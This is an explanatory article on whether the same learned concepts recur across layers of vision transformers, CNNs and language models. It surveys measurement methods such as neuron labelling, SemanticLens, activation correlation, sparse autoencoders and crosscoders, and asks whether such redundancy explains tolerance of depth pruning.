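# Redundancy of learned concepts across the layers of deep networks, and whether it explains tolerance of pruning

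## What does it mean for two layers to hold the same concept?

A deep neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Concept duplication is the presence of the same human-recognisable property, such as "striped" or "dog face", in two or more of those layers. Researchers are interested in it largely because many vision networks tolerate a surprising amount of pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a trained network. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, deleted 20% of the layers of DINOv2, an image model trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. Without retraining, its accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, fell by less than 1% in relative terms. One popular explanation is that the surviving layers held the same concepts as the deleted ones and compensated for their loss. Testing this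 explanation requires a definition of "held the same concept", and the obvious definitions group together cases that respond very differently to pruning.

### Layers and the residual stream

Each layer takes in a long list of numbers and computes another. A neuron, or unit, is one of the numbers a layer computes, and its activation is that number's value for a given input. The weights, which are learned in training, determine how the layer computes its output from its input.

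Two designs dominate computer vision. In a convolutional network (CNN), each neuron in an early layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, and the patch widens with depth. Early layers therefore respond to colours, edges and patterns, and only later ones can process whole objects (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025, *From Colors to Classes*). A vision transformer (ViT) has no such restriction. It cuts the image into squares, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector called a token. The widely used ViT-Base has 12 layers and tokens of 768 numbers, while the DINOv2 model that Viespoli and Nanni pruned has 40 layers and tokens of 1,536.

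A transformer layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens using several attention heads in parallel, each of which gives every token a weighted mixture of information from the others. The feed-forward (MLP) sublayer then processes each token separately. ViTs mostly don't recognise complicated things in early layers, although they could in principle, since attention spans the whole image from the first layer on. When Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the neurons of four ViTs, colours were the main category in the first layer, while objects and living things dominated the late ones.

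The important detail for duplication is how a layer passes on its result. Write h for the vector that enters the layer. What leaves it is

h + g(h)

where g(h) is the layer's update, the part that the layer itself computes. The input h survives intact and the layer only adds to it. Over L layers this gives a running sum: the original token vector, plus the update of layer 1, plus the update of layer 2, and so on up to layer L. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They worked on small language models, but the additive layout is a property of the transformer design and ViTs share it. In their vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" its update back into it. Individual attention heads are additive too, so each head's output is a term of its own in the sum. Whatever a layer has written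 stays in the stream until some later layer subtracts it. Residual CNNs (ResNets) keep a similar running sum, except that a non-linear function acts on the sum along the way.

Multimodal models combine images with text, and the two main kinds are contrastive and generative. A contrastive model such as CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, trained to match each image with the right caption in a shared vector space. A generative model such as LLaVA produces text. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how LLaVA projects the token vectors from CLIP's image encoder into the space of word vectors and feeds them, with the user's text, into a pretrained language model. A generative model therefore contains two stacks of layers with different training histories, so duplication found in the language stack may not exist in the vision stack.

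### Concepts, neurons and directions

Researchers use "concept" loosely for an abstract feature that a set of inputs share. The usual way to find a neuron's concept is to collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Dorszewski and colleagues automated this with a method that matches each neuron's top images against the 20,000 most common English words. In the first layer of a ViT trained on labelled images, it gave 19 neurons the label "green". Those 19 are duplicates within one layer, and a count of neurons per label has to separate them from duplicates across layers. In a user study that Dorszewski and colleagues cite, around 20–30% of neurons had no simple label.

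Part of the reason is polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, such as cars and airplanes. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent concepts as combinations of neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts. Suppose that stripes raise the activations of two neurons by 1, while grass raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The first neuron responds identically to stripes and grass, so its activation alone can't distinguish them. But the sum of the two neurons responds only to stripes and their difference only to grass, so each concept has its own direction in activation space even though neither has its own neuron.

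The case for directions is even stronger in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's behaviour. The stream's coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect "stripes" to line up with one of them.

The main tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector v it computes

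a = σ(W_enc(v − b)), then v̂ = W_dec a + b

where a lists how strongly each dictionary direction is present, v̂ is the reconstruction, b is a learned offset and σ is a non-linear function, in the simplest version one that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of a, which pushes most entries of a to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores a unit by how alike the images that activate it are, and compares SAE units with the original neurons of CLIP. At layer 11 the best original neuron scored 0.50 and the best SAE unit 0.80, with an SAE no wider than the layer itself. The worst SAE unit was below the worst original neuron (0.41 against 0.47), so the gain is not uniform, though at the last layer about 90% of SAE units did better than the originals.

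Researchers can now make such dictionaries for every depth. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Finding the same entry in the dictionaries of two layers does not show that one layer duplicates the other, because an SAE trained on the stream describes everything in the stream at that depth, whichever layer put it there.

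### Stripes at layer 3 and stripes at layer 8

Suppose a 12-layer ViT processes a photograph of a zebra, and layer 3 adds 5 units along a "stripes" direction to the tokens that cover the animal's flank. A researcher examines the residual stream after layer 8 and finds stripes there too. The table gives four possible explanations, with invented numbers. The two middle rows are variants of one case, in which layer 8 writes the concept again.

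| What happened | Stream after layer 8 | Layer 8's own update | Stream after layer 8 with layer 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | 5 stripes | 0 | 0 |
| Written again, independently | 9 stripes | 4 stripes | 4 stripes |
| Written again, using layer 3's stripes | 9 stripes | 4 stripes | 0 |
| Related concept | 5 zebra stripes, 4 fish stripes | 4 fish stripes | 4 fish stripes |

A carried-over concept is at layer 8 only because one earlier layer computed it and nothing erased it. Deleting that earlier layer removes the stripes from every later point in the network. Carry-over seems to be normal for simple properties. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) compares the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features of a network with residual connections. Once the network had computed the simple features, the residual branches passed them forward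 with little modification. The residual and computing branches together built the complex features gradually. Stripes are presumably nearer the simple end, so carry-over should be the default assumption.

Ruling it out requires looking at the update g(h) instead of the accumulated stream. The 2025 paper *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* describes one way to do this in language models, which is to take the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the resulting stream. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and 1 means they point in the same direction. A value near zero suggests that the layer has written something new, a negative value that it has erased something, and a positive value that it has amplified something already there. This is a useful first reading, but it gives one number for the whole update, so a positive value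 might come from stripes or from any other concept in the stream.

Even an update that does contain stripes may not be an independent copy, since layer 8 may have worked out its stripes from those of layer 3. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define a quantity that separates the two possibilities. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j,

δ(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The first term is layer j's update when layer i has already written to the stream, and the second is its update when layer i is missing. If δ is zero, layer j writes the same thing either way. If δ accounts for the 4 units of stripes, removing layer 3 also removes those units, so they can't serve as a backup. Kim and Lim measured δ for neighbouring layers in seven language models. By the end of training, its length averaged between 0.52 and 0.80 times that of the later layer's update, compared with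 0.30 to 0.43 at the start. This ratio compares two lengths and is not the share of the update that depends on the earlier layer. Vision models may give different figures, but a layer can clearly depend strongly on an earlier one, so a finding of "written again" needs a check of δ before it counts as a second source.

In the related-concept case, two layers hold concepts that are similar in meaning but not interchangeable. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that places neurons in a space of meanings, gives the example of the stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. The stripes are semantically similar, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may use them in very different ways. A comparison based on descriptions would score them as near-duplicates, even though the network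 treats them as evidence for different answers. If zebra stripes were represented at layer 3 and boarfish stripes at layer 8, the layer 8 concept could not make up for the loss of the layer 3 one.

These cases are harder to separate in real networks. *Visualizing Residual Networks* (2017) follows single channels (a channel is a unit that a CNN applies at every position of the image) through three consecutive residual layers. One channel hardly changes. Another responds first to slightly curved dark lines, then to loops and tighter curves. A third responds to nothing recognisable in the first layer and to parallel lines in the next two. These are a few hand-picked channels in an old CNN, so they show only that these patterns occur. The channel that moves from curves to loops is hard to classify under any scheme because it builds something more specific on its earlier version. Whether it still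 holds the same concept depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

The difference between carrying and writing matters just as much when comparing whole layers. Suppose every layer writes an update of equal length at right angles to all the others, so that no two updates have anything in common. The accumulated stream after layer 10 still has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the stream after layer 11, because ten of the eleven terms are the same. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, derive this effect in general and measure it in sixteen language models. They warn that low diversity in the accumulated stream is not by itself evidence that particular layers are redundant.

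### What pruning removes

Pruning methods differ in the size of the piece they remove. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves every neuron in place. Unit pruning removes whole neurons or channels. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) gives a typical recipe for removing duplicate neurons within a layer. The recipe finds pairs of neurons in the same layer whose responses are nearly parallel, picks one of each pair at random, sets all the weights into and out of it to zero, fine-tunes the rest of the network, and repeats. Head pruning removes individual attention heads, each of which contributes one term to the running sum.

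Depth pruning, which removes whole layers or whole attention or MLP sublayers, is the kind of pruning most directly relevant to duplication across layers. In a residual network, it replaces h + g(h) with h. The network can still function because the path through it stays open, but every later layer now receives a stream without the update g(h) and computes its own update from that altered input.

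Methods also differ in what they do after pruning. In their review of earlier work, Viespoli and Nanni describe a large family of ViT methods that retrain the network to restore accuracy, and a newer group that doesn't retrain. Some of the newer methods still compensate for the loss, for example by replacing a run of layers with a linear map fitted on a few hundred images. This difference matters a lot for the question of duplication, because retraining lets the remaining layers learn what the network has lost. Good accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a copy existed beforehand. The 20% cut to DINOv2 involved neither retraining nor a fitted replacement, so whatever preserved its accuracy was already in the network.

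### The hypothesis as a chain

Networks are known to survive pruning, but why they do is a separate question. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) notes that criteria that pick removable neurons effectively do not directly explain what those neurons did. Duplication is often offered as the explanation. For example, *Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares attention maps, which show the image regions that a layer draws on, and finds that the layers its method removes have maps much like their neighbours'. In one photograph, layers 3, 4 and 5 all concentrate on a dog's body, and layers 10 and 11 on the face. The paper treats such layers as overlapping in function and safe to prune, but similar maps are not enough to show this. Elhage and colleagues showed that where an attention head takes information from is separable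 from what information it moves and writes, so layers 3, 4 and 5 could all draw on the dog's body and each write different information about it.

Stated in full, the hypothesis makes three claims:

1. Duplication: the network holds the same concepts in more than one layer.
2. Substitution: when one copy is gone, another can do its work.
3. Explanation: this substitution is the reason why pruning does little harm.

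Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true, so each needs its own evidence. Evidence of duplication has to show that a later layer itself writes the concept. A match between two accumulated streams cannot show this.

Similarity between representations does not by itself establish functional redundancy either, as *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) points out. *Skip-It?*, by Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two kinds of redundancy in models that take in images and text. A layer is geometrically redundant if the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the states before and after it is small. It is functionally redundant if the best prediction of the task's answer is nearly the same from either state. Geometric redundancy implies functional redundancy only under a smoothness condition. If the average distance is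 below ε/2, the mean squared difference between the two predictions is below 2(α² + β²)ε, where α and β measure how fast the best prediction can change as the states change. When the answer depends on a small detail, such as faint stripes that separate a zebra from a horse, those constants are large and the bound guarantees little. The definition of functional redundancy also uses the best possible predictor from each state, and the remaining layers of a pruned network are not that predictor.

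Testing for substitution therefore calls for an intervention. One removes the representation of stripes from layer 3, then checks whether decisions that depend on stripes stay the same and whether layer 8's output is the reason. Layer 8's original output might already have been sufficient, or its output might change in response to the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

Testing whether redundancy explains tolerance of pruning requires a further comparison, because a network can tolerate the loss of a layer for other reasons, such as the layer making only a tiny update or holding concepts that the task never uses. Deleting the two stripe-writing layers separately and then together would distinguish these possibilities. If each layer can substitute for the other, deleting either one should do little damage to the network's recognition of zebras, and deleting both should do much more damage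 than the two separate losses added together. If stripes never mattered to the task, deleting both should be about as harmless as deleting one. A positive result would still concern only one concept. Deleting a layer removes all of its concepts, so redundancy can explain the tolerance only if most of those that the task depends on have substitutes.

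## How is the duplication of concepts across layers measured?

Measuring concept duplication requires two choices. The first is which vector to take from each layer, either the accumulated residual stream, which includes every concept carried over from earlier layers, or only the layer's own update. The second is what makes two concepts the same, which could be a shared name, similar images, matching activations or a common direction. Researchers usually discuss the second choice at length and the first much less, although a poor choice of vector can fill the results with carried-over concepts.

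### Counting neurons by label

The simplest approach is to name each neuron's concept and look for names that recur. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, automated the naming. Their method needs a network to study, N unlabelled probe images and a list of M candidate concepts in words. It has three steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns each probe image i into a vector I_i, and its text encoder turns each concept j into a vector T_j. Their inner product, P_ij = I_i · T_j, measures how well the words fit the image. The products form the concept-activation matrix P, with a row for every image and a column for every concept.
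2. The probe images pass through the network under study. For each image, the method averages neuron k's activation over all positions. The N averages form the neuron's activation vector q_k.
3. The neuron's label is the concept whose column of P is most similar to q_k.

Suppose a neuron is active on photographs of zebras and tigers and almost inactive on the rest. The column for "striped" has its high values in the rows for those same photographs, so "striped" becomes the neuron's label.

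The definition of "most similar" matters a lot here. Cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. The best of the four functions that Oikarinen and Weng tried builds on the score

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where t is a concept and B is the set of images that activate the neuron most strongly. The score is high for concepts that fit those images, and subtracting λ log p(t) handicaps concepts that fit almost any image. The final version, SoftWPMI, replaces the sharp boundary of B with a probability that each image belongs to it.

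Once the neurons have labels, duplication within a layer is the number of labelled neurons divided by the number of distinct labels. Dorszewski and colleagues count distinct labels in each layer, so ten "blue" neurons count as one concept. For duplication between layers, one can count the labels that occur in at least two of them. Suppose layer 3 has three "blue" neurons, two "striped" and one "green", while layer 8 has one "striped", two "fur" and one "wheel". Layer 3 then has 2 neurons per label and layer 8 has about 1.3. Pooling the layers gives ten neurons and five labels, or 2 per label, but only "striped" occurs in both. Four of the five surplus neurons repeat a label from their own layer, so the pooled ratio is a poor measure of duplication between layers.

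The method always returns a best label, however bad the fit, so researchers need a cut-off. Dorszewski and colleagues drop neurons whose similarity score is below the mean for their layer. This keeps a comparable number of labelled neurons in every layer, but the cut-off then differs between layers. If two neurons in different layers fit "striped" equally well, one can be kept and the other dropped, which hides a duplicate. A very low cut-off can create false duplicates, because it admits poor labels that may match by chance. Network Dissection, an earlier method that Oikarinen and Weng use as a baseline, had a very low cut-off. It assigned a concept to a neuron if the overlap between the neuron's most active pixels and the concept's pixels exceeded 4% of their combined area.

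The word list and the probe images also affect the count. Oikarinen and Weng tested both on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each neuron stands for one class, so the right label is known. The table gives the average similarity between the method's label and the true class name, according to a text-embedding model.

| Probe images | Candidate concepts | Similarity to true name |
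|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation set | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet validation set | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation set | ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 training set | 20,000 words | 0.37 |
| Broden, a set of images with concept labels | 20,000 words | 0.39 |

The jump to 0.97 comes from a list that contains the right answers, and no such list exists for hidden neurons. With a short list, neurons for different concepts get the same label and are counted as duplicates, while real duplicates can be missed with a long list because one is labeled "stripe" and the other "striped" or "zebra". A neuron for zebras and a neuron for stripes in general also look identical if zebras are the only striped things in the probe images. When Oikarinen and Weng evaluated 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good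 match for 65.5% of them on average, so a shared label is often wrong for at least one of the two neurons.

The choice of which neurons to label determines whether the count includes concepts merely carried over from earlier layers. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the 768 outputs of the final MLP layer in each transformer layer of their ViTs. The MLP sublayer adds these outputs to the residual stream, so a concept that only passes along the stream gets no label there. A recurring label is therefore some evidence that a later layer wrote the concept again, though it doesn't show that the layer did so independently. Oikarinen and Weng found that neurons with a large weight between them usually represent similar concepts, which suggests that in many cases of a recurring label, the later neuron depends on an earlier one.

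Labeling outputs one at a time can also miss concepts altogether. The MLP's outputs use the coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary in principle, so "striped" may be spread over many outputs, none of which matches the concept well enough to be labeled with it.

### Comparing neurons in a space of meanings

Dreyer and colleagues' method, SemanticLens, doesn't use the word list. For each neuron, it collects the images that activate the neuron most strongly (30 are enough on ImageNet), crops them to the region that matters to the neuron, and feeds the crops to a foundation model such as CLIP. The average of the resulting vectors, ϑ_k, represents neuron k. The usual cropping method doesn't work for ViTs yet, so SemanticLens approximates the region from where in the image the neuron is active.

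The similarity of two neurons is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

I_sim(k, j) = (ϑ_k · ϑ_j) / (‖ϑ_k‖ ‖ϑ_j‖)

The redundancy of a set of m neurons is the average, over all of them, of each neuron's highest similarity to any other:

I_red = (1/m) Σ_k max_{j≠k} I_sim(k, j)

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between neurons A and B, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C. A's best match is B at 0.9, B's is A at 0.9, and C's is A at 0.2. The redundancy is the mean of these best-match similarities, (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67.

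This figure takes no account of where the neurons sit. A small adaptation turns it into a cross-layer score, by restricting each neuron's candidates to neurons in other layers:

I_cross = (1/m) Σ_k max_{j: layer(j) ≠ layer(k)} I_sim(k, j)

If A is in layer 3 and the others are in layer 8, the best matches don't change and the score remains 0.67. If A and B are both in layer 3 and C is in layer 8, the pair with similarity 0.9 no longer counts. The best matches are then 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C, and the score drops to 0.17. Dreyer and colleagues define I_red for arbitrary sets of neurons and don't propose restricting it to pairs from different layers, although their semantic space allows comparisons between any two layers.

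Both scores are biased when layers differ in width. Because they use a maximum, adding candidates can raise a neuron's best match but never lower it. Accidental matches are therefore more likely in layers with many neurons, so comparisons between networks need equal numbers of candidates or a correction. Similar backgrounds in the crops can also raise every similarity. Dreyer and colleagues subtract the similarity to a "null" vector representing such background when searching for concepts, but the formula for I_red has no such correction.

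Even without labels, what counts as a duplicate depends on how finely concepts are distinguished. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred dog-related neurons near the output of a ResNet-50. The network has learned specific concepts, such as the fur textures of particular dogs, which may well be evidence for different breeds. Counting by the label "dog" would treat all these neurons as copies, and a foundation model that places all dog pictures close together would also blur the differences. Averaging also misrepresents polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to both cars and airplanes gets a vector somewhere between the two, which may match neither a car neuron nor an airplane neuron in another layer.

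Dreyer and colleagues warn that semantic redundancy may not imply functional redundancy, and give the striped zebra and boarfish as an example. The vectors depend only on which images activate a neuron, not on how later layers use its output. They also cannot distinguish carry-over from recomputation, because a neuron that repeats its input gets the same vector as one that computes the concept afresh.

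SemanticLens partly addresses this problem by tracing how much a neuron contributes to a particular decision, and through which earlier neurons. In one ResNet-50, this tracing linked a neuron for long fur to a grass concept in the layer below, and the neuron turned out to detect long-furred animals on green grass. A second "long fur" neuron elsewhere with no connection to grass would be a worse substitute than you would expect from the images.

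### Correlating activations

An older method ignores meaning and compares only activations. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, applied it to two language models of the time, BERT and XLNet. BERT's 12 layers and its input embedding give 13 vectors of 768 numbers for each word, or 9,984 neurons in total. Dalvi and colleagues recorded the activation of every neuron on roughly 44,000 tokens of text and calculated the correlation between every pair. They converted it to a distance:

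distance(x, y) = 1 − |corr(x, y)|

Because of the absolute value, a neuron whose activation rises whenever another's falls counts as its duplicate. A clustering algorithm then merged the closest neurons, followed by the closest groups, up to a maximum average distance c_t.

With c_t = 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers. Duplication therefore appears common between neighbouring layers and rare between distant ones. But each neuron here is a coordinate of a layer's output vector, so neighbouring layers can correlate just because values carry over from one to the next. The method cannot distinguish this carry-over from a second computation of the same concept.

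In the same analysis, Dalvi and colleagues kept one random neuron from each cluster at c_t = 0.7, which discarded 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's. Classifiers trained on the remaining neurons did as well on average as classifiers trained on all of them. However, at that threshold an average correlation of 0.3 is enough to merge two groups, so many of the "duplicates" were only loosely related. The discarded neurons were also removed only from the classifiers' input. BERT still ran in full to compute the remaining neurons' activations, so the experiment does not show that the model would still work without 85% of its neurons.

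Dalvi and colleagues also tested whole layers with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a layer's activations. They called a layer redundant for a task if its probe performed within 1% of a classifier with access to every layer. On basic language tasks such as identifying parts of speech, up to 11 of BERT's layers were redundant by this measure. They note that these layers may hold the information in different ways. Some layers may also not have computed the information themselves, since probes also detect information carried over from earlier layers.

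Correlation doesn't require a predefined list of concepts, so it can find duplicates that have no name. But its results depend heavily on the inputs. If every photograph of grass in the probe set also contains a cow, neurons for grass will correlate with neurons for cows and can be mistaken for duplicates.

### Clusters of token vectors

Some methods look for concepts in a whole layer's vectors, so they do not need to assume that one neuron holds one concept. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) treats a concept as a cluster of token vectors, which may have a curved shape that no single direction could describe. It first compresses a ViT's 768-number vectors with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. It then runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions without a preset number of clusters and labels sparse points as noise. Each token receives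 a membership score between 0 and 1 for each concept.

To compare a concept with scores P_i at one layer and a concept with scores Q_i at another, they examine every pair of tokens and ask whether both concepts separate the pair to the same degree:

d(P, Q) = average over pairs (i, j) of | |P_i − P_j| − |Q_i − Q_j| |

Suppose four tokens cover a zebra's neck, a zebra's flank and two patches of grass, and that the "stripes" cluster at layer 3 has memberships 1, 1, 0 and 0. If a cluster at layer 8 has the same memberships, the distance is 0. If the layer 8 cluster includes only the neck, the two clusters disagree on three of the six pairs of tokens, those that include the flank, so the distance is 0.5.

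Under this formula, a concept and its exact opposite have distance 0, because they separate the same pairs. More importantly, rare concepts look alike. Two concepts that each cover 1% of the tokens and never occur together have a distance of only about 0.04, since nearly every pair of tokens lies outside both. If each covered 25% of the tokens, the distance would be 0.5. A fixed cut-off would therefore wrongly count some rare concepts as duplicates, so a fair comparison needs a baseline for unrelated concepts of the same frequency.

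Sampling can hide duplicates as well. The clustering is too slow for full datasets, so Vielhaben and colleagues used a quarter of ImageNet's training images and one averaged token from each. HDBSCAN labeled a rather high share of these tokens as noise, and some of them may belong to concepts with too few examples to form a cluster. A concept could then appear at layer 3 and seem absent at layer 8 for that reason alone. The clusters also vary with the random start. For most of the models, runs on the same late layer agreed at only around 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so a score of 0.84 between two late layers is no evidence that they differ.

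As a sanity check, Vielhaben and colleagues counted how often a layer's best match was a neighbouring layer. For image tokens the share was between 90% and 100% in the four ViTs they tested, generally higher than for simpler definitions of a concept. This check assumes that neighbouring layers should be the most alike. That is reasonable for choosing a method, but it means the result isn't independent evidence that neighbouring layers duplicate each other.

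Like neuron labelling in ViTs, the method has an advantage in dealing with carry-over. Vielhaben and colleagues took activations from the last MLP layer of each transformer layer, which are what the MLP writes. A close match between two such clusters suggests that both layers write information about the same tokens. Comparing cluster memberships can't show whether the later layer could do so without the earlier one.

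### Tracing links between concepts

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) measures that dependence more directly. The method builds a graph for one class of images at a time. The nodes are concepts at different layers, and the edges show how earlier concepts contribute to later ones. The method works for both CNNs and ViTs.

The concepts come from two rounds of clustering. The first divides each image into segments according to the network's activations, starting at the top layer and splitting each segment further at the layer below. Each segment then passes through the network alone, with the rest of the image blank, so that its surroundings don't influence the result. The second round groups the segments' activations across images, and the centre of each group represents a concept.

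To link a concept at layer 3 with one at layer 8, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to distinguish layer 3's activations on examples of the earlier concept from those on random images. The direction that best separates the two sets represents the earlier concept. They then use the network's gradients to calculate how layer 8's activations change when layer 3's move slightly in that direction. The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments for which this change brings layer 8's activations closer to the later concept. If that happens for 45 of 50 segments, the weight is 0.9. They repeat the calculation with different sets of random images and discard links that aren't statistically significant.

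A strong edge between "stripes" at layer 3 and "stripes" at layer 8 is evidence that the second depends on the first and so would make a poor backup for it. A missing edge would make the two stronger candidates for independent copies. But the edge weight does not distinguish a concept carried over from layer 3 from one recomputed using it, because in a residual network a change at layer 3 reaches layer 8 both along the residual stream and through the layers in between. The weight also reflects only the direction of the effect, so a tiny but consistent influence scores as high as a large one. Finally, gradients describe small changes around normal operation, so they could miss a later component that takes over only when layer 3's "stripes" is lost completely.

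The top-down segmentation can make different concepts look like duplicates when judged by eye. Each segment at one layer is a piece of a segment at the layer above, so neighbouring layers show parts of the same image regions whether or not they represent the same thing. Restricting the analysis to one class can also hide differences. For example, an analysis of zebra photographs could match two "stripes" concepts without revealing that one of them also responds to fish.

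### Sparse dictionaries at several layers

SAEs provide a dictionary of concept directions for each layer. Each dictionary comes from its own training run, so entry 500 at layer 3 is unrelated to entry 500 at layer 8. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of language models, points out that separate SAEs cannot on their own reveal which concepts different layers share. Researchers have to pair the entries themselves, for instance by the cosine similarity of their directions or by the correlation of their activations on the same images. Matching by activation finds concepts that a later layer represents in a new direction, which matching by direction misses, but it also pairs different concepts that merely occur together.

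The SAEs' settings also affect the result. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest entries for each token and set the rest to zero. Their two main settings are k and the number of entries in the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split "stripes" into entries for zebras, fish and fabric. If the SAE at layer 3 has one general entry and the SAE at layer 8 has three specific ones, a one-to-one comparison gives a poor match even though both layers represent the same property. A small k may leave faint stripes out of a layer's description.

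A crosscoder solves the pairing problem by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. *fmxcoders* (2026), which also concerns language models, gives the general form. With x_ℓ as the activation at layer ℓ,

z = S(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ x_ℓ + b), then x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ

where E_ℓ and D_ℓ are encoding and decoding matrices for each layer, b and b_ℓ are learned offsets, and S is a function that makes z sparse. All the layers share the list z, so an entry means the same thing everywhere. Each entry has a separate direction in every layer, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the entry figures there. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses these lengths to find out which features different training checkpoints of a model share, and the same comparison can be made between layers.

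However, a crosscoder merges too much to be used for finding backups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the removal of duplicate features along the residual stream as an advantage, because it simplifies the analysis of how a model computes something. But a concept gets a single entry whether one layer writes it and the stream carries it forward or two layers write it separately. In the zebra example, the length might rise from 5 before layer 8 to 9 after it. That would suggest a second contribution, but it wouldn't show whether layer 8 needed the first to make it.

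Crosscoders may also exaggerate how much layers share features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies them to pairs of language models and notes that training favours features that help reconstruct both models over features exclusive to one. A crosscoder for several layers also minimises a joint error, so its training probably similarly favours features that span layers.

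Residualised SAEs take the opposite approach and try to remove carried-over information before building the dictionaries. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tested them on two language models, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. They first fit a linear map with an offset that predicts the later layer's activation from the earlier one's. Writing h_3 and h_8 for the stream after layers 3 and 8, the later SAE then trains only on what the prediction leaves unexplained:

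r = h_8 − (A h_3 + c)

These simple maps explained a large fraction of the variation in later layers, which means that much of what an ordinary SAE describes there was already predictable. Residualised SAEs had less repetitive dictionaries, as measured by averaging each direction's highest cosine similarity to another direction, which is similar in form to I_red. In Pythia, at the setting with the largest difference, this average was 0.222 for ordinary SAEs and 0.189 for residualised ones.

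Poduval and colleagues also replaced activations in Pythia with the SAEs' reconstructions, in one layer at a time and then in four layers together. With ordinary SAEs, the joint replacement harmed the model's predictions much less than the separate replacements did when their effects were added up. One would expect this if the separate replacements largely lost the same carried-over information, so that the sum counted it several times. If components back each other up, replacing them together should do more harm than the sum of replacing each alone.

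The method removes carry-over well, but it has a serious drawback for studying redundancy, because the map relies on correlation and ignores causes. Suppose layer 8 detects stripes on its own and adds 4 units whenever layer 3 has added 5. The two copies rise and fall together, so the map learns to multiply the stripes in h_3 by 1.8 and predicts all 9 units in h_8, leaving nothing for the later SAE to find. An independent copy, which could serve as a backup, would disappear from the results along with the carried-over one. The opposite error also occurs. Poduval and colleagues acknowledge that any non-linear structure that the earlier layer predicts stays in r, where it looks new. The residual alone therefore can't establish whether a later layer has recomputed a concept.

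### Rebuilding a layer's update from earlier layers

Cross-layer transcoders focus on updates from the start. A transcoder is a sparse model like an SAE, except that it predicts a sublayer's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also uses the inputs of earlier layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on two versions of CLIP's image encoder. If z_i is the sparse code that the method derives from the input to layer i's MLP, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer j is

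ŷ_j = Σ_{i≤j} c_{i→j}, with c_{i→j} = z_i W_{i→j}

where W_{i→j} is a learned matrix. The reconstructions were close to the real outputs, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

The contribution score of layer i is the part of the reconstruction that its term accounts for, averaged over tokens and images:

C_{i→j} = average of (c_{i→j} · ŷ_j) / ‖ŷ_j‖²

The scores for each target layer add up to 1. Suppose the reconstruction for one token at layer 8 is (4, 0), and that layers 3 and 8 each contribute (2, 0). Each scores 0.5, and the contributions are duplicates because they point the same way. Now suppose layer 3 contributes (2, 2) and layer 8 contributes (2, −2). The sum is again (4, 0) and each scores 0.5, but the contributions are at right angles, so they are not duplicates. An even split of scores is therefore not evidence of duplication, and detecting it would require comparing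 the contributions themselves.

A negative score means that a layer's contribution points against the overall reconstruction. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe this as redundancy between layers, but it doesn't seem to be redundancy in the sense that matters for pruning. If one layer contributes (5, 0) and another (−1, 0), the second partly cancels the first and could not replace it.

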